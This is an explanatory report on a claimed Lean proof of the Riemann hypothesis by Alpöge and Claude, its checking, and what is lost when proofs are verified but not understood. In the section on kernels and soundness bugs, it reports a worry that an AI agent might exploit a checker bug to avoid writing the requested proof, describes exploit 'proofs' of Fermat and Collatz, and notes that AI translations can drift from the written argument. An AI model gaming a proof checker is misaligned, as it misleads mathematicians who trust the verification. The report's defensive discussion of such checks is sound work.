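On 20 November 2026 Alpöge, who had announced the Jacobian counterexample in July, posted a four-page note saying that he and Claude had discovered a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The proof came as about 17 million lines of Lean code, with no paper. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that several independent checking programs had accepted it by the end of that day. However, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain it from beginning to end.

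### What the hypothesis says

The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which starts out as an infinite sum:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

For s = 2 the total is π²/6, or about 1.645. Euler found that multiplying one factor for each prime gives the same total:

ζ(s) = 1/(1 − 2^(−s)) × 1/(1 − 3^(−s)) × 1/(1 − 5^(−s)) × …

This works because every whole number is a product of primes in exactly one way. The sum therefore contains information about primes, even though its definition doesn't involve them.

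In 1859 Bernhard Riemann let s be a complex number. The sum then has a total only if the real part of s is greater than 1, but Dunn (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn*, explains that there is exactly one smooth way to extend the function to every complex number except 1. The extended function obeys a reflection formula, which relates its value at s to its value at 1 − s:

ζ(s) = 2^s × π^(s−1) × sin(πs/2) × Γ(1 − s) × ζ(1 − s)

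Here Γ is a function that extends the factorials. The sine is zero at s = −2, −4, −6 and so on, which makes the zeta function zero there too. Mathematicians call these zeros trivial. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the other zeros have real part ½, so they lie on a vertical line in the complex plane called the *critical line*.

The Riemann hypothesis is connected to primes through the smallest number that every whole number from 1 to x divides. For x = 10 this number is 2,520, and for x = 100 it has 41 digits. Its natural logarithm is roughly x (about 94 for x = 100), and each prime power up to x adds the logarithm of its prime to the total. The hypothesis is true if and only if the difference between this logarithm and x never grows much faster than √x. As in the Mertens conjecture, each pair of zeros contributes a wave to the difference. A zero with real part 0.7 would make a wave that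 grows like x^0.7, so the primes would be much less regular than the hypothesis allows. Yates (2026) points out in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians have proved hundreds of results by assuming the hypothesis is true.

### What Alpöge released

The code has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, according to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap*. Two files state the main theorems and derive them from the other 175,185. Volunteers counted around 819,000 theorems and lemmas, with almost no comments explaining what they are for. Besides the Riemann hypothesis, the code proves a form of the *generalised* Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same statement about Dirichlet L-functions. These are relatives of the zeta function that track the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15.

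Axiom's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups is more than twice as long as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but Axiom's agents worked from articles that people had written, which readers can still consult. For the Riemann hypothesis, the code was the only complete published account.

Alpöge did have a prose version, which he said ran to more than 250,000 pages and would be inappropriate to post. Its first theorem began by observing that a number other than ½ is either greater or less than ½. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that three days later Alpöge admitted the page count was a "joke". The real length was about 60,000 pages. He had generated the text from the Lean code and made it as long as he could, because he finds big numbers funny and "figured I can't produce anything readable anyway".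 He also guessed that most of the argument would turn out to be unnecessary.

### The outline of the proof

Readers quickly worked out the argument's outline. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated atlas on Bartosz Naskręcki's website, divides the argument into one hard estimate and two steps of a familiar kind.

The estimate concerns a weighted sum over powers of primes. For a given number y, each power n of a prime p, up to y, contributes (y/n − 1) × log p to the sum. The sum should be close to y log y − (1 + γ)y, where the constant γ is about 0.577. Let G(y) be the sum minus this expected value. For y = 10, the sum is about 9.114 and the expected value about 7.254, so G(10) is about 1.861.

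If the Riemann hypothesis is true, G(y) always stays within about 0.046 × √y of log 2π, which is about 1.838, apart from a tiny correction. For y = 10 this allows a difference of about 0.146, and the actual difference is 0.023. The proof has to go in the other direction, from limits on such remainders to the hypothesis:

1. *An upper limit.* The proof combines remainders like G, using positive weights, and shows that the combination never exceeds y^(1/2 + 9ε) anywhere between some large number Y and Y^(3/2). Here ε can be as small as one likes, and there are suitable values of Y as large as one likes. The proof sets no lower limit.
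2. *No zeros to the right of the line.* A zero with real part 0.7 would add a wave that grows like y^0.7. Once one allows for their growth, such waves average out to zero over a long range. A total that never rises far above zero can't then spend much time far below it either, which leaves no room for the wave. The proof makes this precise with the *Mellin transform*, a relative of the Fourier transform that would show the wave as a spike. Because the weights are positive, the spikes from different remainders can't cancel.
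3. *Reflection.* If the zeta function had a nontrivial zero with real part 0.3, the reflection formula would give it another with real part 0.7, and step 2 has excluded that. All the nontrivial zeros must therefore lie on the critical line.

A program has checked steps 2 and 3 separately, taking the upper limit as an assumption. Mathematicians can also explain these two steps, but they do not yet understand why the upper limit holds.

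### Stepanov's method and a chain of theta lifts

Alpöge describes the argument for the upper limit as a descendant of a method that the Soviet mathematician Sergei Stepanov published in 1969. Stepanov's method deals with the counts behind the murmurations, which are the numbers of solutions that an equation such as y² = x³ − x + 1 has in remainders on division by a prime p. The counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis is that each count differs from p by at most a fixed multiple of √p.

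Stepanov's idea was to build a polynomial that has the x-value of every solution as a root m times over. A polynomial can't have more roots than its degree, even when repeated roots are counted each time they occur. For example, (x − 1)²(x − 3)² has degree 4 and two roots, each counted twice. So if a polynomial has degree 1,000 and every solution's x-value is a root ten times over, there are at most 100 such values.

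A larger m improves the limit only up to a point. Apart from constants, the error is m + p/m. With p = 10,000, this is 1,010 for m = 10, 200 for m = 100, and 1,010 for m = 1,000. The error is smallest when m is about √p, and it is then also on the order of √p.

This method also gives only an upper limit. The lower limit comes from a companion equation, dy² = x³ − x + 1, where d is not the remainder of any square on division by p. The two equations have 2p solutions in total, so an upper limit for one gives a lower limit for the other.

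Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to repeated roots. The usual test for a repeated root is to differentiate the polynomial, and nobody can differentiate a whole number in the same way. The new proof fills the gap with *theta lifts*. A theta function is a series such as 1 + 2x + 2x⁴ + 2x⁹ + …, in which the exponents are squares. Ramanujan's false formula for coefficients involved one with alternating signs. Theta functions have hidden symmetries, and functions with symmetries of this kind form a much larger class, called *automorphic forms*. A theta lift uses a theta function to turn an automorphic form with one set of symmetries into one with another set. Lifts can be chained, with the result of each going into the next.

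In the proof, each lift plays the same role as one more repetition of the root. For a sum over prime powers up to X, the chain has about √X lifts, so a sum up to a million needs about a thousand of them. Claude suggested this length, and Alpöge wrote that it would make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". He also asked what else the length could have been. If each lift counts as one repetition, Stepanov's best choice of m also suggests a length of about √X, so Claude's suggestion is less arbitrary than it looks.

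### Where Alpöge led and where Claude did

As a student, Alpöge had secretly planned to work on the Riemann hypothesis decades later, and had tried to learn every tool it might need. One prompt for the attempt was an argument about Siegel zeros among OpenAI's results. Siegel zeros would be exceptions to the generalised Riemann hypothesis very close to the number 1. Tao (2026) had proposed an exercise for exploring the arguments against them that October, in *An experimental AI-math challenge*. Alpöge recognised OpenAI's argument as Stepanov's method without the repeated roots.

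By his account, he set out to combine two ideas that already worked together in a simpler setting and guided Claude to where something similar should work for the primes, after which Claude "far outpaced" him. The timeline in his note runs from 6 October to 16 November. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a Quanta Magazine report that contrasts this long, expert-guided work with OpenAI's October release of 377 results, most of which came from a single prompt.

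Alpöge has little mastery of the automorphic forms that the later parts of the argument depend on, and he wrote that he was presenting it "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". For the parts that relied on Claude's expertise, he paraphrased an AI-written summary, warned that it "might make zero sense" and referred readers to the Lean code. He had a correct proof that he could not yet explain. Lucas also had an idea that worked before he fully understood why, but he had to wait for a correct proof.

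Brian Conrad, a mathematician at Stanford, told the New York Times that it was "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof in this state. Persiflage (2026), in *Initial Thoughts on RH*, disagreed and asked whether Alpöge should have thrown it in the trash. Persiflage argues that a proof once could not exist unless its author understood it, but that proof and understanding are now "quite different things". The post compares Alpöge to someone who takes a book off the shelf in a library that contains every possible book. A footnote accepts a reader's objection that this suggests a lack of agency. The objection seems right, since Alpöge chose where to look, unlike a program that lists every string of symbols.

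On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalised hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems in it. Persiflage doubted the proof but gave these reports little weight, because ChatGPT often presents easily fixed errors as serious. Mathematicians could read Masullo's draft, unlike the computer code, but they could not confirm it as they could the code.

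### Attempts to read the code

The day after the release, Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo posted a 164-page guide to the proof, and replaced it a day later with a 265-page version. He explains in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein 2026) that he wrote the guide with three AI systems and covered only the zeta function. He derives the Riemann hypothesis from a "main inequality", an upper bound on a weighted sum over prime powers, and two further estimates that follow from published theorems. He reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses in classical language, none of which he proves outright, and takes some of the inputs from the Lean code. Readers can therefore see why the inequality is enough, but must still rely on the code to know that it is true.

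Naskręcki's atlas breaks the argument into 14 components and links 107 definitions and theorems to their places in the code. One of the checking programs went through 1,484,729 such items, so the atlas covers only the main ones. The rest are harder to map. A GitHub user, jae-63, tried to match each entry in Alpöge's timeline to part of the code by searching for names and reading selectively, but some of the matches rest on weak evidence. The creator of the treemap used a program to guess which field of mathematics each file belongs to, and only about half of its guesses matched those of a language model that read the files.

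The proof is difficult partly because it draws on so many fields. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador compared it with four others, including the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The Riemann proof's steps were spread over the most fields, the equivalent of 12, and it had the highest share of links between steps in different fields, at 29 per cent. Zador warns that he is not a mathematician and that programs sorted the steps by field. But the number theorist Filippo Nuccio also said that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

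According to Zador, Tao said on a podcast in October that AI still could not tackle the Riemann hypothesis, and in March that such a problem would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between existing areas. Nobody has yet found a new type of mathematics in the proof. Judging by Zador's figures, it is closer to a new connection between existing areas.

The proof is less alien than its length suggests, because specialists already understand many of its ingredients. The situation is almost the reverse of the classification of finite simple groups, where few people knew the plan. People soon knew the plan of this proof, but the new arguments that fill it in have no human author who can explain them all.

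### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Volunteers also tried to shorten the code. They found that the final argument takes up only 6.6 per cent of it. The rest builds the tools the argument needs, many of them established theories that nobody had yet added to Lean's library. Jay (2026) recounts in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that deleting everything the final theorems never use would have saved only about 8 per cent, and that the volunteers could not get the trimmed version to compile.

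On 25 November Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, posted a new version he had made with colleagues and Claude. It proves the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original's length, and the checking programs accepted it too. Claude wrote all the code and documentation. Sernau said little about the method, except that he expanded the definitions until he had one long, flat proof, looked for simplifications, and then condensed the result again.

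This might help when, for example, two files define the same object under different names and prove the same ten facts about it. Someone who tidies one file at a time will find nothing to remove, but the duplication is obvious once the definitions are expanded. But some savings required different mathematics. For example, Sernau replaced the parts connected with Vandiver's conjecture, a statement about number systems built from roots of unity.

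Jay estimated from the ratio of code to prose in the original that a written version of the short proof might take fewer than 1,300 pages. The estimate uses Alpöge's joke figure of 250,000 pages. The real figure of 60,000 gives about 310 pages, although compact code may need more explanation per line.

At one line per second without a break, the original would take about 200 days to read and the short version about 21 hours. A determined person could now go through every step, which nobody could have done before. The shortening also showed that most of the original length came from the way Alpöge and Claude had written the proof, so the length didn't measure how hard the theorem is. It also showed that the proof doesn't need the material on Vandiver's conjecture, which is a small part of knowing what the proof does depend on.

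But a short proof can still be hard to follow. Sernau posted a second edition with a clearer structure, explanations and a guide for readers. These changes made the proof longer again, at about 300,000 lines of code, four times as many as the compact edition. When he released the two editions, no mathematician had read the whole proof, and there was still no paper.

### Tao's order of digestion

Alpöge and his collaborators announced two other results on the same day as the Riemann hypothesis. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, listed all three in order of how "digested" they were:

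- First came a proof by Alpöge, Tristan Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without internal friction. They showed that solutions can break down in finite time with no outside force. Their paper is readable, and a Lean version accompanies it.
- Next was Alpöge and Buckmaster's proof of the same thing for the Navier–Stokes equations. (OpenAI's proof in September had needed an outside force.) The general strategy is clear. A computer constructs an approximate solution that repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales, and the proof then shows that an exact solution lies nearby. But the paper still needs proper writing up.
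- The generalised Riemann hypothesis came last, because it existed only in Lean.

The three results are ordered by how much work is left for people who want to know why they are true. The order has nothing to do with certainty, since all three relied heavily on AI and have Lean proofs. A result can move up such a list. The Jacobian counterexample, for example, went from a bare formula to a geometric explanation in four days.

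Tao expected the Riemann hypothesis to take longer, but noted that mathematicians at least have a human author to consult. Alpöge can help more with the strategy and its origins than with the automorphic forms, for which he relied on Claude, but he has promised to study the argument, simplify it and write it up properly. Scott Aaronson expected distilling the ideas to take years.

Experts soon began presenting the proof to one another. On 1 December, eleven days after the release, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into the main lecture theatre of Cambridge's mathematics department to hear Jack Thorne talk about it, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

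## What a machine check of a proof guarantees

By the time Thorne gave his talk, the maintainers of Lean and its library had certified the Riemann proof as correct, although nobody could yet explain all of it. The certification took about a day. Human readers had much more trouble with an earlier long proof.

### The referees of the Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler stated that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramids in which grocers stack oranges. This arrangement fills π/√18 of the space, or about 74 per cent. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson proved Kepler's statement in 1998. *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) outlines the argument, which first reduces an infinite packing to a small cluster of balls around a central one. Any counterexample would then correspond to a graph on a finite list, and a computer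 shows for each graph that the distances and angles can't fit together.

The proof of the Kepler conjecture follows a similar plan to the four-colour proof but uses far more code. The 1997 proof of the four-colour theorem needed fewer than 3,000 lines of C. Hales, Harrison and colleagues (2009) report in *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* that Hales's programs had more than 50,000 lines and Ferguson's had 137,000.

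The referees held a seminar on the proof at Eötvös University in Budapest for three years. Every detail they checked was essentially correct, but they could not check them all. They reached "a strong degree of conviction", a verdict people usually quote as "99% certain". A journal published the full proof in 2006, although the referees had not fully certified it.

Hales had already announced Flyspeck, a project to remove the remaining doubt by writing the whole proof in a language that a program could check. The name comes from the initials of "Formal Proof of Kepler". In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026), he estimates that the project took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. The last large calculation, in 2014, verified more than 23,000 inequalities in about 5,000 hours of processor time on Microsoft's cloud computers, and a second run at Radboud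 University in the Netherlands gave identical results.

### How a small program can check a large proof

Formal mathematics consists of definitions, statements and proofs. This Lean code has one of each:

```
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k

theorem double_isEven (m : Nat) :
    IsEven (m + m) :=
  ⟨m, (Nat.two_mul m).symm⟩
```

The first line defines a number n as even if there is a k with n = 2k. (Nat stands for the whole numbers from 0 up, and Prop for a statement that someone might prove.) The next two lines state the theorem that m + m is even for every m. The last line is the proof, or *proof term*, which has to supply a suitable k and a reason why it is suitable. Here k is m itself, and the reason is Nat.two_mul, the fact from Lean's library that 2 × m = m + m, with the two sides swapped by ".symm".

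The kernel checks that the term proves the statement. It expands the definition of IsEven, substitutes m for k, and gets m + m = 2 × m, which the term must prove. It then compares this equation with the one the term proves. If the term gave m + 1 as the value of k, the two would not match and the kernel would reject the proof.

People rarely write long proof terms by hand. They write instructions that Lean follows to build a term, or let a search program or an AI model find one. These methods don't have to be reliable, because the kernel checks the finished term.

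Flyspeck used this division of labour to rule out its possible counterexamples. Hales and colleagues give a small problem of the kind involved, which is to show that no numbers x and y satisfy all four of these conditions:

x − 1.42y ≤ 3.15, x + y ≤ 6, x ≥ 5, y ≥ 0

Multiplying the first inequality by 0.7 and adding the second gives 1.7x + 0.006y ≤ 8.205. But x is at least 5 and y is at least 0, so the left-hand side is at least 8.5, which is a contradiction. Finding a good multiplier can be hard, and Flyspeck left it to ordinary software that makes rounding errors. The proof assistant only had to multiply and add. A bad multiplier would not have produced a contradiction, and the proof would have failed. Flyspeck dealt with 43,078 such problems in about 15 hours.

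The Flyspeck team did most of its work in HOL Light, a proof assistant whose kernel is a few hundred lines long and has ten rules of inference and three axioms. A careful person can read all of it, unlike the 187,000 lines behind the original proof. The team also recorded the steps of the main argument and replayed them in a second program. People can rely on such a check without knowing whether the proof's author was careful, honest or human.

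### Four questions

The kernel can only test the proof it receives against the statement it receives. Kevin Buzzard explained what else people need to test in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post he published eight days before the Riemann proof appeared. He proposed four questions to ask about Lean code, particularly if an AI system wrote it:

1. Does the formal statement say what people mean by the theorem?
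2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove that statement?
4. Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

Buzzard illustrates the first question with a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts it as a statement, but nobody can prove it, so someone should eventually notice the mistake.

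A statement that is too easy to prove is more dangerous. Flyspeck's final theorem is that for every packing of balls of radius 1 there is a number c such that, for every r ≥ 1, a sphere of radius r contains at most

πr³/√18 + cr²

of the balls' centres. Each ball has 1/r³ of the sphere's volume, so the density is at most about π/√18 + c/r, and the second term vanishes as r grows. Now suppose someone writes instead that for every packing *and every r* there is a suitable c. One can then pick a new c for each r, as large as necessary, and the limit excludes nothing. The new theorem uses the same symbols and is trivially true. A kernel would accept a short proof of it, and nobody would have learned anything about oranges.

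Sometimes the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. Buzzard counts about 38 such cases among the 290 results in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960. The main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper, and OpenAI had not claimed otherwise.

Code can be hard to compile just because of its size. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own computer ran out of memory, and he had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores. Even if a file compiles, it might display one theorem and prove another. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a blog post, warns that Lean lets authors change its notation and run their own programs during compilation. These features are useful to mathematicians, but they make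 such a mismatch possible.

Compiled code can also add an assumption to a proof. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) proves Fermat's theorem in a few lines by exploiting a Lean function that cuts a piece out of a text. For a position far beyond the end of the text, the function's definition gives an empty piece, but the compiled version returned the whole text. This made it possible to prove that the same piece was both empty and not empty, and any statement follows from a contradiction. The error was not in the kernel. The trick needs a command that runs compiled code and accepts the result without proof, and Lean records each use of this command as an extra axiom, which is visible to anyone who lists the axioms the theorem depends on.

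Kernels can have bugs too. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, made with AI assistance. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and keep halving it when it is even, or tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd, you always reach 1. The disproof had no visible gaps but exploited a mistake in Lean's kernel. Another user reduced it to a short proof of a plainly false statement, and the developers had a correction ready an hour after he reported it. skybrian quotes the developers' account in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, a post on the forum Tildes.

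The usual protection is to run several checkers written by different people, in the hope that they don't share a bug. The Lean developer Joachim Breitner explains in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that this worked well for years, but AI models then became very good at finding bugs. Some people also worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug to avoid writing the proof it was asked for. Breitner has not seen one do so without being told to, but he still wrote a new checker, con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it never accepts a false theorem.

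That proof has to assume something, and it assumes set theory. Gödel also showed that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Hales finds some reassurance in a 1997 result that translates a logic closely related to Lean's into set theory with extra axioms about very large sets. A contradiction in that logic would therefore produce a contradiction in this stronger set theory.

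### The checks on the Riemann proof

The day after Alpöge's announcement, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four of Buzzard's questions.

Stating the hypothesis was the easy part, because Alpöge didn't have to write his own formal statement. Mathlib, Lean's main library, has more than 700 contributors and already contained one, which *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described. The statement is that if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor of the form −2(n + 1) for a natural number n, then the real part of s is ½. The "+ 1" is there because Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so the excluded values are −2, −4, −6 and so on. The zeta function has no value at 1, but functions in Lean need a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one and the statement excludes that point.

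Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, compiled all 175,187 files on the day of the announcement. He found that the five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms:

- two statements that imply each other count as equal
- one can choose an element from any collection that is not empty
- one can treat related objects as a single object, as when 1/2 and 2/4 become the same fraction

Most mathematicians use all three axioms without comment. The list also rules out the trick with the piece of text. Alpöge's code runs on Lean 4.33.1, which still had that fault, but a proof that exploited it would have needed a fourth axiom.

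To answer the third question, the community wrote a separate file that contains only the theorem's statement and relies only on Mathlib. Two programs, Comparator and a mode of con-leche, confirmed that Alpöge's theorem has exactly this statement. Sutherland also compared 8,322 Mathlib files with the official copies and found them identical, so nobody had changed the definition of the zeta function there.

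For the fourth question, Sutherland rechecked every file with Lean's kernel. He also exported the finished proof as 62 gigabytes of data, which can't run hidden instructions. Nanoda, an independent kernel written in a different programming language, accepted the export after 28 minutes, and con-leche accepted it after just over three minutes. An older version of con-leche could not check the proof because it did not support one of the constructions in it, but it did not report a mistake.

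Rubinstein compiled the code, listed the axioms, and ran Lean's kernel and nanoda again at the University of Waterloo, finishing on 21 November with the same results. He and Sutherland both ran their checks with Anthropic's Claude Code. Claude also wrote much of the proof, so this would be a weakness if nobody else had checked. Dozens of other people compiled the code and produced the same export, and anyone with about 100 gigabytes of memory can download the export and run a checker.

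Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, argues in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that believing a machine check is still basically an appeal to authority, and that he doesn't know a result is true until he has studied it and convinced himself. Most people who believe the Riemann hypothesis do rely on somebody's word, but they only have to rely on it for the claim that certain programs ran and accepted the proof. Other people can test that claim without knowing any number theory.

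### The Navier–Stokes proof and its paper

Flyspeck proved the Kepler conjecture but did not show that the 1998 proof was correct. Hales kept revising the argument to make it easier to formalise, and in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (2024) he described it as "completely transformed". His team also corrected hundreds of small errors. Hales and colleagues therefore wrote that they could not call the original proof formally verified.

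The same gap can arise unnoticed when an AI system does the translating. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1, which is never negative when x is at least −1. They wrote a faulty proof of this based on the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the polynomial is 1 and the product is −1. They then asked ChatGPT to write the argument in Lean. It returned a valid proof based on the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted this proof, but their original argument was still wrong.

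They found similar differences in OpenAI's September proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down under a smooth outside force. OpenAI described the Lean code accompanying its paper as a formalisation of the paper's results. In one lemma, about the smoothness of an equation's solution, the paper controls the solution's first m derivatives by requiring control over m + 4 derivatives of the function it starts from, but the Lean code requires m + 5. Both arguments add up contributions from infinitely many frequencies. These shrink like 1/k³ in the paper, where k is the size of the frequency, and like 1/k⁴ in the code, which requires one more derivative. Both sums are finite in two dimensions, so this difference gives no reason to think the paper is wrong, but Lean has not checked the paper's version of the lemma.

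In another place, the code and the paper use different arguments. To show that two solutions of the same problem must be identical, the paper bounds the effect of the pressure in terms of the size of the difference between the two velocities. The bound in the code also depends on how fast that difference changes from place to place, and neither bound can easily replace the other. The paper's argument relies on a published theorem that the code avoids, so the Lean check doesn't show whether the paper uses that theorem correctly.

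Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they don't say that the paper is wrong. They attribute the mismatch to how such translations are made. The AI system starts from the written proof and revises its code until Lean accepts it as a proof of the theorem, but no step tests whether the code still follows the written argument. If the written argument contains a mistake, the system has to depart from it to succeed. Translating the code back into English doesn't solve the problem, because someone would have to check that translation too.

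They also prove that no program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, and that the task is harder than predicting whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. This result is about all possible texts, so it didn't prevent them from comparing one paper with one piece of code, and others can do the same. But the comparison takes a lot of work, and Lean doesn't do any of it. Lean checks only the code, so the same file would pass even if the paper were full of mistakes or didn't exist.

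This matters because mathematicians learn from papers and reuse their lemmas. Someone who needs the paper's estimate with exactly m + 4 derivatives can't cite the Lean code for it. Torres points out that the Riemann proof avoids the problem because it has no written version. The problem will return as people write one, and readers will have to check a guide such as Rubinstein's separately.

### Reading the definitions

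A machine check of a proof is of little use unless someone understands what the theorem states. Understanding the statement of the Riemann hypothesis takes some familiarity with complex numbers and with Mathlib's definition of the zeta function. Understanding the statement proved in Flyspeck takes even less. Hales and colleagues proved a list of elementary facts about their definitions of terms such as square root, π and distance, as evidence that the definitions mean what readers expect.

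Checking the statements of other theorems takes much more reading. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. Axiom's statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the 26 sporadic groups. As of November, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully. He thought the best evidence that the statement was correct was that Axiom's code proves it.

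That is real evidence that no group is missing from the list, but not that the list contains no extra ones. If Axiom had defined the Monster incorrectly, the true Monster would probably be missing, so the theorem would be false and the agents could not have proved it without exploiting a bug. If a definition were too broad, the theorem would establish only that every finite simple group is on a list longer than the real one, and every kernel would accept the proof. Somebody who knows what the sporadic groups are has to read the definitions to rule this out.

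## What is lost when a result is verified but not understood

Even when people have read the definitions, every checker has accepted the proof, and nobody doubts the theorem any more, an explanation of why it is true can still be missing. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes Kevin Buzzard's remark about the Riemann hypothesis that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Nobody had an explanation before Alpöge's proof, and the proof did not provide one, although mathematicians had expected a proof to do so. Destroying something people already had, such as a student's reason to enter a field, would be a different kind of loss and would need different evidence.

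### How Thurston emptied a field

William Thurston, an American geometer and Fields medallist, thought he had once damaged a field by proving correct theorems. In his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, he recalls his early work on foliations, which divide a space into layers like the pages of a book. He proved major results faster than he could write them up. Within a couple of years, other mathematicians were leaving the subject and advising students to avoid it because they thought Thurston was cleaning it out. He believed plenty of good questions were left. He had assumed people wanted answers, but later decided that they wanted even more to understand the subject themselves (and to get credit for their own theorems).

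In his next field, the geometry of three-dimensional spaces, Thurston mostly worked on teaching people how he thought. The field flourished, but this time he drew the opposite complaint. In 1993, Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn warned about insights presented without complete proofs. As De Toffoli and Duede recount, one of their examples was Thurston's theorem about many of these spaces, which they called a "roadblock rather than an inspiration". Other people could not safely build on it, and would get little credit for filling in the details. In his essay, written as a reply, Thurston argued that the job of mathematicians is to advance human understanding of mathematics, and that proving theorems is only part of it.

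A Lean proof addresses Jaffe and Quinn's worry, since anyone can build on a theorem that a reliable checker has accepted, but it doesn't address Thurston's. Thurston recalls that people left foliations even though his theorems were correct and he had published the most important ones. This is only his recollection, and fields also lose people when fashions change, but it shows that the danger doesn't depend on AI.

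### Ideas that other people can use

Yehuda Rav argued in a 1999 essay, *Why Do We Prove Theorems?*, that most of a proof's value lies in what it contains besides the conclusion. According to Enayat, Rav's list of these contents includes methods, constructions, strategies and connections to other problems. Rav imagined a machine, PYTHIAGORA, that would instantly determine whether any properly stated conjecture is true. He thought it would end mathematics, because people would stop having the ideas that lead to new conjectures. One of his examples was Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. In trying to prove it, mathematicians developed methods now used throughout number theory, which a yes-or-no answer would not have given them.

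Two cases in Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, show the difference. Henry Cohn had tried for years to find the densest packing of balls in eight dimensions when Maryna Viazovska did it in 2016. He could follow her method, and within about a week the two of them and three colleagues had used it to settle 24 dimensions. Shinichi Mochizuki's papers on the ABC conjecture, which relates the prime factors of two numbers to those of their sum, have had much less influence. Cohn is willing to assume that Mochizuki's proof is valid, but other mathematicians have not fully understood it and so can't use its ideas. (Many also doubt that it is valid, and a formal proof would at least settle that.)

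A proof that nobody has made intelligible is like what programmers call "technical debt", a shortcut that saves work now but creates more work later. Cohn finds that AI systems often produce cryptic proofs full of unnecessary complications, and that going through them can be awful. The mathematical community also gives less credit for polishing a discovery than for making it, so few people have much reason to do the remaining work.

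In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) say that a machine-verified proof transmits a single bit, verified or not verified. That is true of the checker's verdict, but the proof also contains every step, so people can look for any method in it. Readers of Alpöge's code worked out its outline within days, but the record of the Pythagorean triples computation seems to contain no method beyond the solver's own. So whether a method is lost or only delayed depends on the proof.

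### Which assumptions matter

In 1936 Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn studied a function that satisfies a reflection formula much like the zeta function's but has zeros off the critical line, so the reflection formula alone can't prove the Riemann hypothesis. Their function is a combination of two Dirichlet L-functions, and it cannot be written as a product with one factor for each prime. Any proof of the hypothesis has to use a property of the zeta function that this one lacks, and a person who understands the proof can point to the step that uses it.

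Alpöge's proof passes this test in outline, because its main estimate concerns sums over prime powers. Nobody understands why the estimate holds for the functions in the proof, so nobody can yet say which other functions it would hold for.

Lean can partly substitute for understanding a proof. Anyone can delete an assumption from a theorem, run the checker again and see which lines fail. This shows where the proof uses the assumption, but not whether the theorem needs it, because another proof might not use it. To find that out, someone has to produce such a proof or a counterexample. An AI system might find either, but people would then have to explain that result too.

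### Asking the wrong question

Cohn also argues that people can't simply hand over their questions and collect the answers. Someone who lacks a crucial piece of understanding can't work out what they need to know, so they are unlikely to ask the question that would help them most.

An old example, which DeMillo and Lipton use for another purpose, illustrates this. Euler found that V − E + F = 2 for a solid with V corners, E edges and F flat faces. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a square picture frame with mitred corners gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0, and a cube with a cube-shaped cavity inside gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Mathematicians argued for about a century before they settled which solids the formula applies to.

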